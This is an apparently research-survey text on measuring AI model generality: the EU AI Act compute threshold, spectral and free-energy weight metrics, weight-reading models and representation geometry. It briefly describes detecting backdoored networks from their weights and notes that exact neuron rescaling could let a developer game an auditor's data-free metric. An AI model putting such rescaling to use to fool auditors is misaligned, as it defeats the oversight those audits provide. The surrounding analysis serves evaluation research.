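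The European Commission must adjust the $10^{25}$ compute threshold when technological developments require it, according to its *General FAQ*. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among that year's priorities, based on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but by April the Commission had not committed to one (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July. Mondaq's summary of the changes in *EU AI Act News* covers deadlines, new prohibitions and overlaps with other laws, but does not mention compute. The threshold therefore appears to be still in force in October 2026.

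### Why the proxy works better within a family

Developers often release a family of models that differ in size but share a design, a training method and much of their data. Within such a family, training compute is a good guide to generality. In their work on observational scaling laws, Ruan and colleagues found that the logarithm of training compute accounted for more than 90% of the variance in the first principal component of benchmark performance within each family. A typical family has only three to five sizes, and a straight line can easily fit so few points, but the pattern held in many families, including some trained mainly on code.

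The relation is looser across model families. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between parameter count and the general factor, which means parameter count accounts for about 29% of the variance. This percentage is not strictly comparable with Ruan et al.'s, because they used compute instead of parameters. Still, we should expect a gap of this kind, given how much developers differ in efficiency.

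Parameter count has a particular weakness as an internal measure. Anyone can add a million neurons to a network and multiply their outputs by zero, which raises the count and changes nothing the network does. No developer has a reason to do this, but a popular design raises a similar problem in practice. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP step contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the parameters in use, the formula gives

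$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP},$$

whereas all 671 billion would give $6.0 \times 10^{25}$. The lower estimate is the right one, since idle experts perform no operations, and it puts the model below the $10^{25}$ threshold. As a guide to ability, however, neither parameter count is obviously the right one. The idle experts can store knowledge that the model needs for other tokens.

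Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, also breaks the link between training compute and generality. Suppose a company uses $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train a large model and then trains an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of its output. Training the small model takes $4.8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, less than half the criterion for a general-purpose model, though the small model may gain much of the larger one's skill. Under the guidelines, the compute used to train the large model does not count towards the small model's total. If the output is not publicly accessible, a provider checking against the $10^{25}$ threshold must include the compute used to generate it, even for samples it discarded.

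Finally, training compute leaves out the computation a model uses to answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google had the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM write 40 worked solutions to each GSM8K arithmetic problem and took the most common answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% with a single solution to 74.4%, with the same weights and about 40 times the computation per problem. Similarly, the scores of models that reason at length before answering depend on how long users let them run, even though their parameter count and training compute are fixed.

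### What brain size predicts

Biologists have long faced a similar problem with brain size. Pietschnig and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 86 studies with over 26,000 people and found that brain volume correlates with intelligence test scores at around 0.25. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave correlations from 0.10 to 0.37. At 0.25, brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variance in scores, so it is a very poor way to tell which of two people will score higher.

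Brains also differ in design from one species to another. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel et al., 2014) reports that an African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human, but nearly 98% of them are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex has only 5.6 billion, compared with about 16 billion in ours, so humans rank ahead of elephants when only cortical neurons are counted. Neuron counts for the forebrain also help explain how crows and parrots, with small but densely packed brains, can rival monkeys on some tasks.

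The cortical count fails elsewhere, however. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen et al., 2014) estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, about twice the human number. Nobody has shown that these whales outperform people across a wide range of tasks, though whales are hard to test and we may underrate them. How neurons are wired and what an animal has learned must also matter. The parallel with AI is loose, since a parameter is more like a connection between neurons than a neuron, but in both cases a count predicts best among systems built to the same plan.

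### How fast does a fixed threshold drift?

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of ability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Researchers usually measure its progress by how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) analysed models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. If it halves every $h$ months, then after $t$ months a given amount of compute achieves what would have taken $2^{t/h}$ times as much at the start.

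EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, 34 months before October 2026. Here is the calculation if the trend continued over that time.

| Halving time | Gain per year | Gain over 34 months | Compute in October 2026 that matches $10^{25}$ FLOP in December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3× | 111× | $9 \times 10^{22}$ |
| 8 months | 2.8× | 19× | $5 \times 10^{23}$ |
| 14 months | 1.8× | 5.4× | $2 \times 10^{24}$ |

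On the central estimate, a developer could now match a 2023 model that was at the threshold with about a twentieth of the compute. At the fast end of the range, the new model would not meet the $10^{23}$ criterion. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which is between the rates in the first two rows.

These figures need some care because Ho and his co-authors measured how well models predict text. Their estimate may not hold for breadth of ability, and it leaves out improvements made after the main training run. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) also questioned whether algorithmic progress has a single rate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier work implied that training efficiency rose about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. When they tested important innovations separately on small models and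 added estimates for others from the literature, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design, and that advantage grows with the scale of training. If they are right, small models have benefited much less than large ones, and equivalents near $10^{23}$ FLOP are less reliable than those near $10^{25}$.

The largest training runs have grown too. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that their compute was growing by a factor of four to five a year, which would multiply it by 50 to 95 over 34 months. This matters because the European Commission interprets "most advanced" as a level of capability that changes over time. A model just above $10^{25}$ FLOP may now be far behind the leaders, and Bertuzzi reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. So the threshold increasingly covers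 models that are not among the most advanced of their time, and it also misses models as capable as those it was meant to cover in 2023. Raising it would reduce the first problem but worsen the second.

### A cheap, early filter

The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and says it will keep looking for other criteria that are easy to apply, possibly including benchmarks. Compute is easy to estimate, which matters to small companies that only need to know whether the rules apply to them. It can also be estimated before the main training run begins, when there are no trained weights to inspect or answers to score. Providers should estimate it then, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass $10^{25}$ FLOP.

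Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that outsiders can check a model's training compute, for instance against records of the chips used. They consider it the most suitable metric currently available for a first filter, which picks out models for closer scrutiny, including evaluations of their capabilities. They do not think compute alone should determine what safeguards a model needs.

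This is a good defence of compute as a filter, and it explains why a measure that needs trained weights could not simply replace compute. But the two kinds of error have different remedies. If the filter catches a weak model, its provider has both the benchmark results and a strong motive to contest the classification. A distilled or unusually efficient model that stays below the threshold triggers no notification, so somebody else has to notice how capable it is.

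## Can the weights alone show how good a model is?

A data-free metric is a number calculated from a model's weights alone. The simplest example is parameter count, which ignores the values of the weights, but other data-free metrics use those values. A good one would help anyone who downloads a model without its training data judge how good the model is, and leaked test questions could not inflate it.

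### The spectrum of a weight matrix

Multiplying a vector by a weight matrix $W$ stretches it by different amounts in different directions. The squares of these stretching factors are the eigenvalues $u_1, u_2, \dots$ of $W^{\top}W$, and they make up the spectrum of $W$.

Before training, the weights are random, and nearly all the eigenvalues of a large weight matrix fall within a band that random matrix theory predicts. In many trained networks, a few eigenvalues are far larger than the rest, so the histogram of eigenvalues has a long tail. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney built their theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation on this observation. Regularisation is anything that keeps a network from merely memorising its training examples, and in their view training provides some of it even when no one adds it deliberately. As a matrix picks up correlations from the data, its tail becomes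 heavier.

The theory describes the tail by a power law,

$$\rho(u) \propto u^{-\alpha}, \qquad u_{\min} \le u \le u_{\max},$$

where $\rho(u)$ is the density of eigenvalues around $u$. If $\alpha = 2$, the density at 100 is a hundredth of the density at 10. If $\alpha = 4$, it is a ten-thousandth. A smaller exponent therefore means a heavier tail and, according to the theory, a better model.

With $n$ eigenvalues above the cut-off $u_{\min}$, the usual estimate is

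$$\hat\alpha = 1 + \frac{n}{\sum_{i} \ln (u_i/u_{\min})}.$$

Multiplying the matrix by a constant scales $u_i$ and $u_{\min}$ equally, so the estimate stays the same. The choice of cut-off matters more. Software usually picks the one that brings the fitted curve closest to the histogram, but *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) warns that moving the ends of the fitted range can change $\hat\alpha$ even when the spectrum has hardly changed. Two matrices with similar exponents can also have quite different largest eigenvalues.

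### Do better models have smaller exponents?

The best-known evidence comes from Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*. They examined hundreds of public models with WeightWatcher, a free program that computes each layer's spectrum and fits the exponent $\alpha$. They expected $\alpha$ between 2 and 4 in well-trained networks and took values far above 6 as a bad sign. A looser rule in common use puts well-trained layers between 2 and 6. As *PALM* (2026) states it, a layer with $\alpha$ below 2 is over-trained, and one with $\alpha$ above 6 looks no different from a random layer.

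Martin and colleagues also tested norms, such as the largest eigenvalue $u_{\max}$, which measure the size of a matrix. A combined metric, weighted alpha, averages $\alpha \log u_{\max}$ over the layers. Across 19 ResNet image classifiers, weighted alpha ordered roughly 94% of the pairs correctly by accuracy, compared with roughly 90% for $\log u_{\max}$ alone. Both metrics ranked a smaller set of five ResNets perfectly, but accuracy in that set rises with depth, so counting the layers would have given the same ranking.

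The results for language models were less consistent. OpenAI's first GPT and its successor GPT2-small have the same design, but GPT had poorer training data. The average exponent correctly showed GPT to be worse, with some layers as high as 12, whereas GPT2-small had none above 6. Weighted alpha wrongly rated GPT as better, at 7.0 against 9.6 for GPT2-small, because many of GPT's matrices had unusually small norms. Among the three larger GPT2 models, weighted alpha fell with size, as it should, from 9.7 to 7.7 to 7.2, while the average exponent barely moved, at 3.82, 3.97 and 3.81. Since the average exponent identified the badly trained model but only weighted alpha ranked the good ones, somebody with an unfamiliar model would need to know in advance whether it was well trained to choose the right metric.

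Developers have used $\alpha$ more for finding faults than for ranking models. During one phase of training Bielik 11B v2, a Polish language model, its developers ran WeightWatcher on every saved version to look for over-trained or under-trained layers (*Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, 2025).

### Later tests on language models

In a larger test, described in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022) trained 360 transformers to translate German into English. They varied the amount of data, the width, the depth and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and compared 28 metrics with translation quality. Metrics of the spectrum's shape, such as $\alpha$, generally correlated with translation quality better than norms did.

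The norms mostly followed the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. A small gap does not make a model good, since a model that scores 30% on both has no gap. When Yang and colleagues included networks trained with very large learning rates, the trend for the shape metrics across the whole collection could run opposite to the trend within each group of similar networks.

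A further test compared the metrics with model size across 51 pretrained language models from families such as BERT and GPT2. It assumed that larger and deeper models in a family are better. No metric showed a particularly strong rank correlation with size, and even a perfect one would have shown only that the metric can recover what a parameter count already provides. On a grid of 24 small BERT models, one shape metric correctly rated wider models as better but rated deeper ones as worse.

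A model can have more layers with exponents in the recommended range and still perform worse. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) compared ordinary language models with versions that replaced the usual rescaling step with a function that bounds the activations. In one comparison, with 118 million tokens of training text, 92% of the altered model's layers had an exponent below 6, compared with 64% of the ordinary model's, but the altered model's prediction error on new text was 28% higher.

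### A free-energy measure

A theory of why spectra should predict quality would help in judging such cases. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, propose one based on Bayesian statistics. All the layers of a network but the last turn an input into a vector of features, and the final matrix $W$ turns the features into $m$ outputs. They ask how probable the training answers would be if the features stayed as they are and the final weights were random. Good features make the training answers more probable. The free energy is the negative logarithm of this probability, so lower is better.

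Calculating the free energy normally requires the training data. Wilson and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the final layer reproduces the training answers exactly, and that $W$ is the smallest matrix that does so. The matrix then carries enough information about the features and answers to stand in for the data. For models trained on the same data, some terms cancel, which leaves

$$\mathcal{F} = \frac{\lambda}{2m}\,\mathrm{Tr}(W^{\top}W) - \frac{1}{2m}\log\det (W^{\top}W) + \frac12 \log\frac{2\pi}{\lambda}.$$

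The trace, Tr, is the sum of the eigenvalues, and the log-determinant is the sum of their logarithms. The constant $\lambda$ expresses how small the random weights are likely to be. Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives the value that minimises $\mathcal{F}$, which is one divided by the average eigenvalue. With that value,

$$\mathcal{F} = \frac{1+\log 2\pi}{2} + \frac12 \log\frac{A}{G},$$

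where $A$ is the arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues and $G$ is their geometric mean, the $m$-th root of their product. For eigenvalues 4 and 1, $A = 2.5$ and $G = \sqrt{4 \times 1} = 2$, so the ratio is 1.25. The ratio can never be less than 1, and it equals 1 only if all the eigenvalues are the same.

The measure is therefore lowest for an even spectrum, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a heavy tail is a good sign. To connect the two, Wilson and colleagues study a family of heavy-tailed spectra and prove that, under certain assumptions, it has an optimal "heaviness". But if the family's shape parameter is fixed, this heaviness is proportional to the average eigenvalue, apart from a constant shift, so the optimum seems to concern the scale of the spectrum more than the length of its tail.

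Language models also violate the assumptions behind the formula. They do not reproduce their training text exactly, and their training uses a different error measure from the one in the derivation. They usually have more outputs than features, because they have one output for every token in the vocabulary. For that case, Wilson and colleagues use a mirror-image formula based on $WW^{\top}$. They acknowledge that this formula is not strictly valid for comparing models with feature vectors of different lengths, but they find that it works surprisingly well for such comparisons.

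| Models | Benchmark | Rank correlation of free energy with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Public image classifiers | ImageNet | −0.71 |
| Six Pythia models, 410 million to 12 billion parameters | LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | −0.66 |
| Six Qwen3.5 models, 2 billion to 397 billion parameters | MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | −0.77 |

The correlations have the signs the theory predicts, but six models is a very small sample. Ranking six models at random would give a correlation at least as strong as Pythia's, in the predicted direction, about 9% of the time, and one at least as strong as Qwen3.5's about 5% of the time. The measure also has to be compared with parameter count, which alone ranks the six Pythia models perfectly by LAMBADA accuracy in the results their developers published.

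The image results exclude vision transformers and networks trained with dropout (randomly switching off some activations) just before the last layer. The measure showed no correlation in either group.

Wilson and colleagues also followed single models through training and found that the free energy tracked the test error closely, with correlations above 0.96 for two Pythia models. But for these curves they chose $\lambda$ using the point in training where the test error was lowest, which requires test data. When they recalculated $\lambda$ at every stage for an image classifier, the correlation was poor.

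### Same function, different weights

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, attack the whole approach because it can give very different values to networks that compute the same function. Their simplest example is a network with two layers,

$$\phi(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x),$$

where ReLU replaces negative entries with zero and leaves the others alone. For any positive number $b$, it makes no difference whether we multiply a vector by $b$ before or after this step, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(bz) = b\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. We can therefore multiply the first matrix by $b$ and divide the second by $b$:

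$$\tfrac{1}{b} W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b W_1 x) = \tfrac{1}{b}\, b\, W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x) = \phi(x).$$

This is a function-preserving reparametrisation, because it changes the weights but none of the outputs. It also multiplies the eigenvalues of $W_1^{\top}W_1$ by $b^2$. If they are 4 and 1, setting $b = 3$ makes them 36 and 9. We can give the largest eigenvalue any positive value by choosing $b$, without changing what the network does, so it can't be a reliable sign of quality.

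This particular argument does not apply to metrics based on ratios of eigenvalues. The two means become 22.5 and 18, but their ratio is still 1.25, and the exponent $\alpha$ does not change either.

Mason-Williams and colleagues add that averaging a metric over both layers doesn't change their conclusion. This is true of weighted alpha whenever the two layers have different exponents, but not of the average of the log norms, which Martin and colleagues also used. In the example, the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue rises by $\log 9$ in the first layer and falls by $\log 9$ in the second, so the average stays the same.

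### Replacing trained layers with random ones

To test $\alpha$, Mason-Williams and colleagues used an earlier finding that some trained layers are dispensable. They took 100 small networks trained on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and reset one layer at a time to its weights from before training or filled it with new random ones. The trained networks averaged 96.8% accuracy, and each layer's average exponent was between 3.8 and 4.8, well inside the recommended range.

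Resetting the third, fourth or fifth layer alone lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, but often raised that layer's exponent far above 6. Resetting the first layer produced similar exponents but lowered accuracy by 40 points. Replacing any layer's weights with new random ones reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing, yet that layer's exponent was sometimes still around 5. In a separate check of 10,000 random, untrained layers, a small share also had exponents between 2 and 6.

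The larger models gave similar results. The team randomised each layer ten times in two image classifiers, ResNet34 and a vision transformer, and in the language models GPT2 and GPT2-Large, which has 774 million parameters. In all four models, the correlation between a randomised layer's exponent and the model's performance was between −0.13 and 0.01. The team could randomise many layers of the vision transformer and the language models with little loss of performance.

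These replacements preserve a network's function only approximately. Resetting the third, fourth or fifth layer left the MNIST networks' answers unchanged on 96 to 97% of the test images, but raised their average loss by at least 0.30. The geometric mean of the probability they gave to the correct digit therefore fell by about a quarter or more.

A defender of $\alpha$ could also point out that an exponent above 6 is supposed to mean that a layer looks random, and the reset layers were random. On this reading, $\alpha$ can describe a layer correctly without showing whether the network needs that layer. The experiment also compares damaged copies of one model, whereas Martin and colleagues wanted to rank different models that had all been trained normally. A metric can be useful for ranking models without causing good performance.

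Two further experiments on MNIST tested whole networks. In the first, the team kept every layer's exponent at 2 to 6, 10 to 12 or 18 to 20 throughout training. The three groups performed about equally well, but worse than normally trained networks (the 18-to-20 group reached 90.2%). In the second, the team varied the spectrum of the starting weights. Networks with standard starting weights finished with exponents between 2 and 6, but some that started above 6 also learned well and finished outside that range. Only networks that started with very small exponents, between about 1 and 3, failed to learn.

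A model can therefore perform well without an exponent between 2 and 6, and exponents in that range may be common in public models partly because of how developers set the starting weights. But the team's claim that such metrics are unrelated to performance is too strong. Their experiments show that $\alpha$ doesn't cause good performance and can easily mislead, but it could still correlate usefully with performance among models trained in similar ways.

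### Does the objection reach the free-energy measure?

Mason-Williams and colleagues directed most of their argument at $\alpha$, so we have to infer what it implies for the free energy. Their rescaling does not change the ratio of means, so it does not affect the free energy at the best $\lambda$. It does affect the free energy at a fixed $\lambda$, which Wilson and colleagues used for their training curves. For example, with eigenvalues 4 and 1, the best $\lambda$ is 0.4 and the free energy is 1.53. If we keep $\lambda$ at 0.4, triple the final layer and divide the layer before it by three, the free energy rises to 4.43 even though the outputs do not change.

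A more selective rescaling changes the ratio of means as well. Suppose that two ReLU neurons feed two outputs, the first through a weight of 2 and the second through a weight of 1:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are again 4 and 1. If we double the weights coming into the first neuron and halve the weight going out of it, the network computes the same function, but both eigenvalues become 1 and the ratio drops from 1.25 to 1, the best possible value. Rescaling neurons by different factors can change $\alpha$ in the same way. Many language models allow a similar change because they multiply each feature by a trained constant just before the final matrix, so one can double the constant and halve the corresponding weights.

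Unlike the layer replacements, this rescaling is exact, so the objection also applies to the free energy at the best $\lambda$. The failure may matter little for released models, since ordinary training does not rescale neurons at random. But it would matter if a developer rescaled them deliberately to get a good score from an auditor.

The ranking results also use only the last layer. When Mason-Williams and colleagues randomised the first layer of their MNIST networks, accuracy dropped by 87 points, but the final matrix didn't change, so its free energy must have stayed the same. A more relevant test for ranking normal models would use models from many developers, with size and training compute as the baseline.

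### Training a program to read weights

Researchers can train many small networks, measure how well each performs, and fit a second program that predicts performance from statistics of the weights, so they don't have to choose a formula in advance. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) reports that in 2020 Thomas Unterthiner and colleagues used this method to account for at least 98% of the variance in performance. Kabra and colleagues note that such results come from populations of small models and that nobody has verified them for large language models. The method also needs many example networks with known scores, which would be prohibitively expensive to train at the size of current leading models.

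To get more than a single score, Kabra and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to read other networks' weights, which they fed in row by row, much like tokens of text. These networks were one-layer transformers with about 2,000 parameters. The language model first learned to predict what such a network would output. Its accuracy stalled at 45% when it had to compute an entire block of the calculation at once. When the researchers split the calculation into five steps and used ordinary code for the simple operations between them, accuracy reached 99% on networks outside its training data.

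They then trained a reader to answer questions about defects, such as whether a network has dead neurons, and tested it on backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular trigger in the input sets off. The reader's training included no backdoored networks, but it gave a backdoored network a higher suspicion score than a clean one in 93% of random pairs for one common type of backdoor, and in 81% across four types. At a threshold that caught 94% of the common type, it also flagged 20% of clean networks. Kabra and colleagues estimate that feeding in whole weight matrices becomes impractical beyond a few million parameters.

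General-purpose models can attempt such work without special training. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) sets 42 tasks on networks with 2,000 to 7 billion parameters. In ten of these tasks, the model may analyse the weights with numerical tools but may not run the network. It has to work out, for instance, what task a small network was trained for, or what further training taught a network. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.93 on these ten tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.74. These scores are lower bounds, because runs that an automatic audit flagged count as zero until somebody reviews them.

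Another five tasks are closer to testing for general ability, because the model must tell whether a network has a skill that an edit to the weights could unblock or never learned it. The three Claude models scored about 0.5, which Marasini and colleagues describe as essentially guessing, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.26. These agents could often recognise what a small network does, but they could not reliably tell a blocked skill from a missing one.

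Even correct readings of the weights may depend heavily on what the reader already knows about common datasets. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5, without tools, the plain-text weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Claude correctly named CIFAR-10, a popular set of photographs of animals and vehicles, for networks trained on it, but also named it for three networks trained on pictures of fast food.

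Ahmed then changed the order of the outputs in a CIFAR-10 network. Claude still grouped the four vehicle outputs together, but it labelled them according to the dataset's usual order, so all the names were wrong. When he scrambled the weights, which reduced the network's accuracy to 8%, Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence. These are mostly single runs with one model, but they show that a correct answer about a familiar dataset is weak evidence of understanding the weights.

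Ahmed's study responded to a report by Takehi and colleagues, who had GPT-6 Astra read and edit weights directly. Astra could name the game that a small network had learned to play. But when it was given two language models, it could not tell from the weights alone which one was sycophantic (inclined to agree with whatever the user said). It could tell when it also inspected the models' attention patterns, which exist only while a model is processing input.

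## Does the geometry of a model's representations track its ability?

A representation is the vector that a layer produces for a token. Researchers treat it as a point in a space with one dimension per entry in the vector. If we run 10,000 texts through a model and keep the layer's vector for the last token of each, we get a cloud of 10,000 points in a space of perhaps 4,000 dimensions.

The shape of this cloud might depend on how good the model is, but it isn't obvious how. A better model may need more dimensions because it draws more distinctions, or fewer because it discards information in the text that doesn't matter. Researchers have found evidence for both patterns.

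### Two ways to count dimensions

Effective rank measures how many directions a cloud or a weight matrix really uses. Write the points as the rows of a matrix, subtract each column's average, and let $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ be the singular values, which are the matrix's stretching factors. They show how far the cloud spreads along each of its main directions. With $p_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$ as the share of direction $i$, the effective rank is

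$$\mathcal{R} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

Four equal singular values have shares of 0.25 each, so the exponent is $\ln 4$ and the effective rank is 4. If the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the exponent is 0.168 and the effective rank is about 1.2, because nearly all of the spread is in one direction. Some researchers use the squares of the singular values instead, which would give 1.003 in the second case. Values from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

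Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the cloud, even if the cloud is curved. Points along a coiled spring spread across three dimensions, but the distance along the wire is enough to locate each one. Their intrinsic dimension is therefore 1, while their effective rank may be close to 3.

A common way to estimate intrinsic dimension uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. If the points are evenly spread nearby and the intrinsic dimension is $d$, then for a fraction $x^{-d}$ of the points, the second neighbour is more than $x$ times as far away as the first. For $x = 2$, that is half of the points on a line, a quarter on a flat sheet, and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) applied this and two related methods to 28 open models. The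 estimates were mostly between 5 and 37, although the models' vectors have 768 to 4,096 entries.

Rotating a cloud of points changes neither its effective rank nor its intrinsic dimension, but rescaling its coordinates can change the effective rank even when the model still computes the same function. If a cloud spreads equally in two directions, its effective rank is 2, and multiplying one coordinate by 10 lowers it to about 1.4. The true intrinsic dimension would stay the same, though an estimate from a limited number of points might change.

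### How the shape changes during training

A language model's prediction error falls almost steadily during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, but its effective rank falls, rises and then falls again. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in saved versions of two open model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia, with between 160 million and 12 billion parameters. The representations first collapsed onto a few directions, then expanded two- to threefold, and finally contracted.

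To find out what the models were learning in each phase, Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of a simple program. The program finds the longest stretch of the preceding text that also occurs in the training data, and counts which words followed it there. Pythia's predictions matched the program's most closely late in the expansion, which suggests that the model was then mostly learning common short phrases. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mainly during the contraction that followed.

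A model can therefore have the same effective rank at two points in its training and be much more capable at the later one. OLMo-2 7B's representations even began to expand again late in training. Nobody could infer a model's ability from its effective rank without knowing how far its training had gone.

Later training can also raise or lower the rank. Li and colleagues followed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through three further stages of training. Its effective rank rose while it learned to imitate example answers, and rose again while it learned which of two answers people prefer. The rank fell during reinforcement learning, in which a program checked the model's answers and rewarded correct ones. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the model solved more after reinforcement learning than before it when allowed 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when allowed 256. The lower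 rank therefore coincided with more reliable but less varied answers.

*Less is More* (2025) reports that intrinsic dimension, measured around individual tokens, drops markedly when a model is trained on a specific supervised task, and that a rising dimension typically accompanies overfitting. Li and colleagues found an increase instead, but they used a different measure and studied a different kind of training, so the two results are compatible. Together they show that a rise or fall means little by itself.

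A further experiment by Li and colleagues casts doubt on whether the directions with the most variance matter most. When they deleted the ten highest-variance directions from Pythia-1B's representations, its accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, hardly changed (85% compared with 84%). When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 23%, slightly below chance. Li and colleagues conclude that a good measure should use the whole spectrum, as effective rank does. But effective rank still weights each direction by its variance, even though the ten highest-variance directions were not needed for this model's accuracy on SciQ.

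### Comparing finished models

The strongest positive result concerns image classifiers. In *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Yadav (2026) examined 52 public classifiers from 13 families, with 1.2 to 306 million parameters. Yadav used a close relative of effective rank, $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the main directions of the final representations. More accurate classifiers tended to have higher values. After adjustment for parameter count, the correlation between this measure and accuracy was 0.67 when the measure was computed on ImageNet photographs and 0.75 when it was computed on CIFAR-10, a different set of images.

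These correlations are substantial, and the measure needs no labelled data. But Yadav did not adjust for model family or training method, so newer designs with better training could partly explain the correlations.

For language models, the correlation between dimension and accuracy reversed sign. It was −0.96 among eight models fine-tuned to judge whether a film review is positive. The most accurate, ELECTRA-base, reached 95% with a dimension of 1.3, while BERT-tiny reached 83% with a dimension of 4.4. The reversal makes sense if the measure partly reflects the task, since a single axis is enough to separate positive reviews from negative ones, but sorting photographs into a thousand categories takes many.

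Yadav also analysed 15 text-generating language models but did not measure their accuracy. The reported correlation of 0.69 is between the final dimension and the logarithm of its ratio to the first layer's dimension. Both quantities include the final dimension, so some correlation is expected regardless of the models' ability. The individual values also do not appear to rank the models by ability. OPT-125M, one of the smallest models, had the highest dimension at 40.7, and GPT2-XL, with about 12 times as many parameters, had the lowest at 4.2.

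Yadav tested for causation by adding noise to the final representations of three image classifiers. The dimension rose and accuracy fell, which Yadav interprets as evidence that geometry affects performance. But this is the opposite of the pattern across the 52 classifiers, where a higher dimension went with better accuracy. Noise also destroys information directly, so the change in dimension may be only a side effect. In one classifier, the dimension rose from 10 to 229 while accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points.

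### Conflicting signs for intrinsic dimension

Earlier work found that image networks with a lower intrinsic dimension in the last layer tend to perform better. Joshi and colleagues tested whether this holds for language models answering multiple-choice questions. Within the Llama family, models with a lower last-layer dimension tended to be more accurate, but the strength of the correlation varied greatly between datasets. When they included every model that beat a simple baseline, the correlation disappeared. They call the last-layer dimension a very weak proxy for how well a model generalises.

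The estimate also depends on the prompt. Joshi and colleagues found that adding worked examples to a prompt generally lowered the dimension of the last layer, although the weights stayed the same.

Llama also differs from other families in how intrinsic dimension relates to uncertainty. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses 2,244 prompts to compare the dimension at each layer with the uncertainty of the model's prediction at that layer. In GPT-2 models, a higher dimension went with more uncertainty. Pythia models showed the same relation from the middle layers onwards, but in Llama a higher dimension went with less uncertainty until the late layers. Uncertainty is not the same as error, but because this relation differs between families, intrinsic dimension is a poor basis for comparing them.

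Some of the disagreement may come from the texts that researchers use. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compared texts that end in a noun with texts that end in a preposition, mainly in the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. The noun texts had the higher intrinsic dimension in nearly every layer, but they ended in more than 2,600 different words, while the preposition texts ended in only about 43. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each kind, with 400 texts per word, the order reversed.

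Representations of the same word cluster together, so the result of an estimator that looks at each point's 128 nearest neighbours depends on how many points each word has. If every word has 400 points, the neighbours all belong to the same word, and the estimator measures how much a single word varies with context. If every word has only 10 points, most of the neighbours belong to other words, and the estimator measures the variety of the vocabulary. With $N$ texts and $k$ neighbours, the change begins at $N/k$ different words, or about 78 for 10,000 texts and 128 neighbours. Two laboratories with different test texts could therefore rank the same models differently.

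### A controlled test with 108 models

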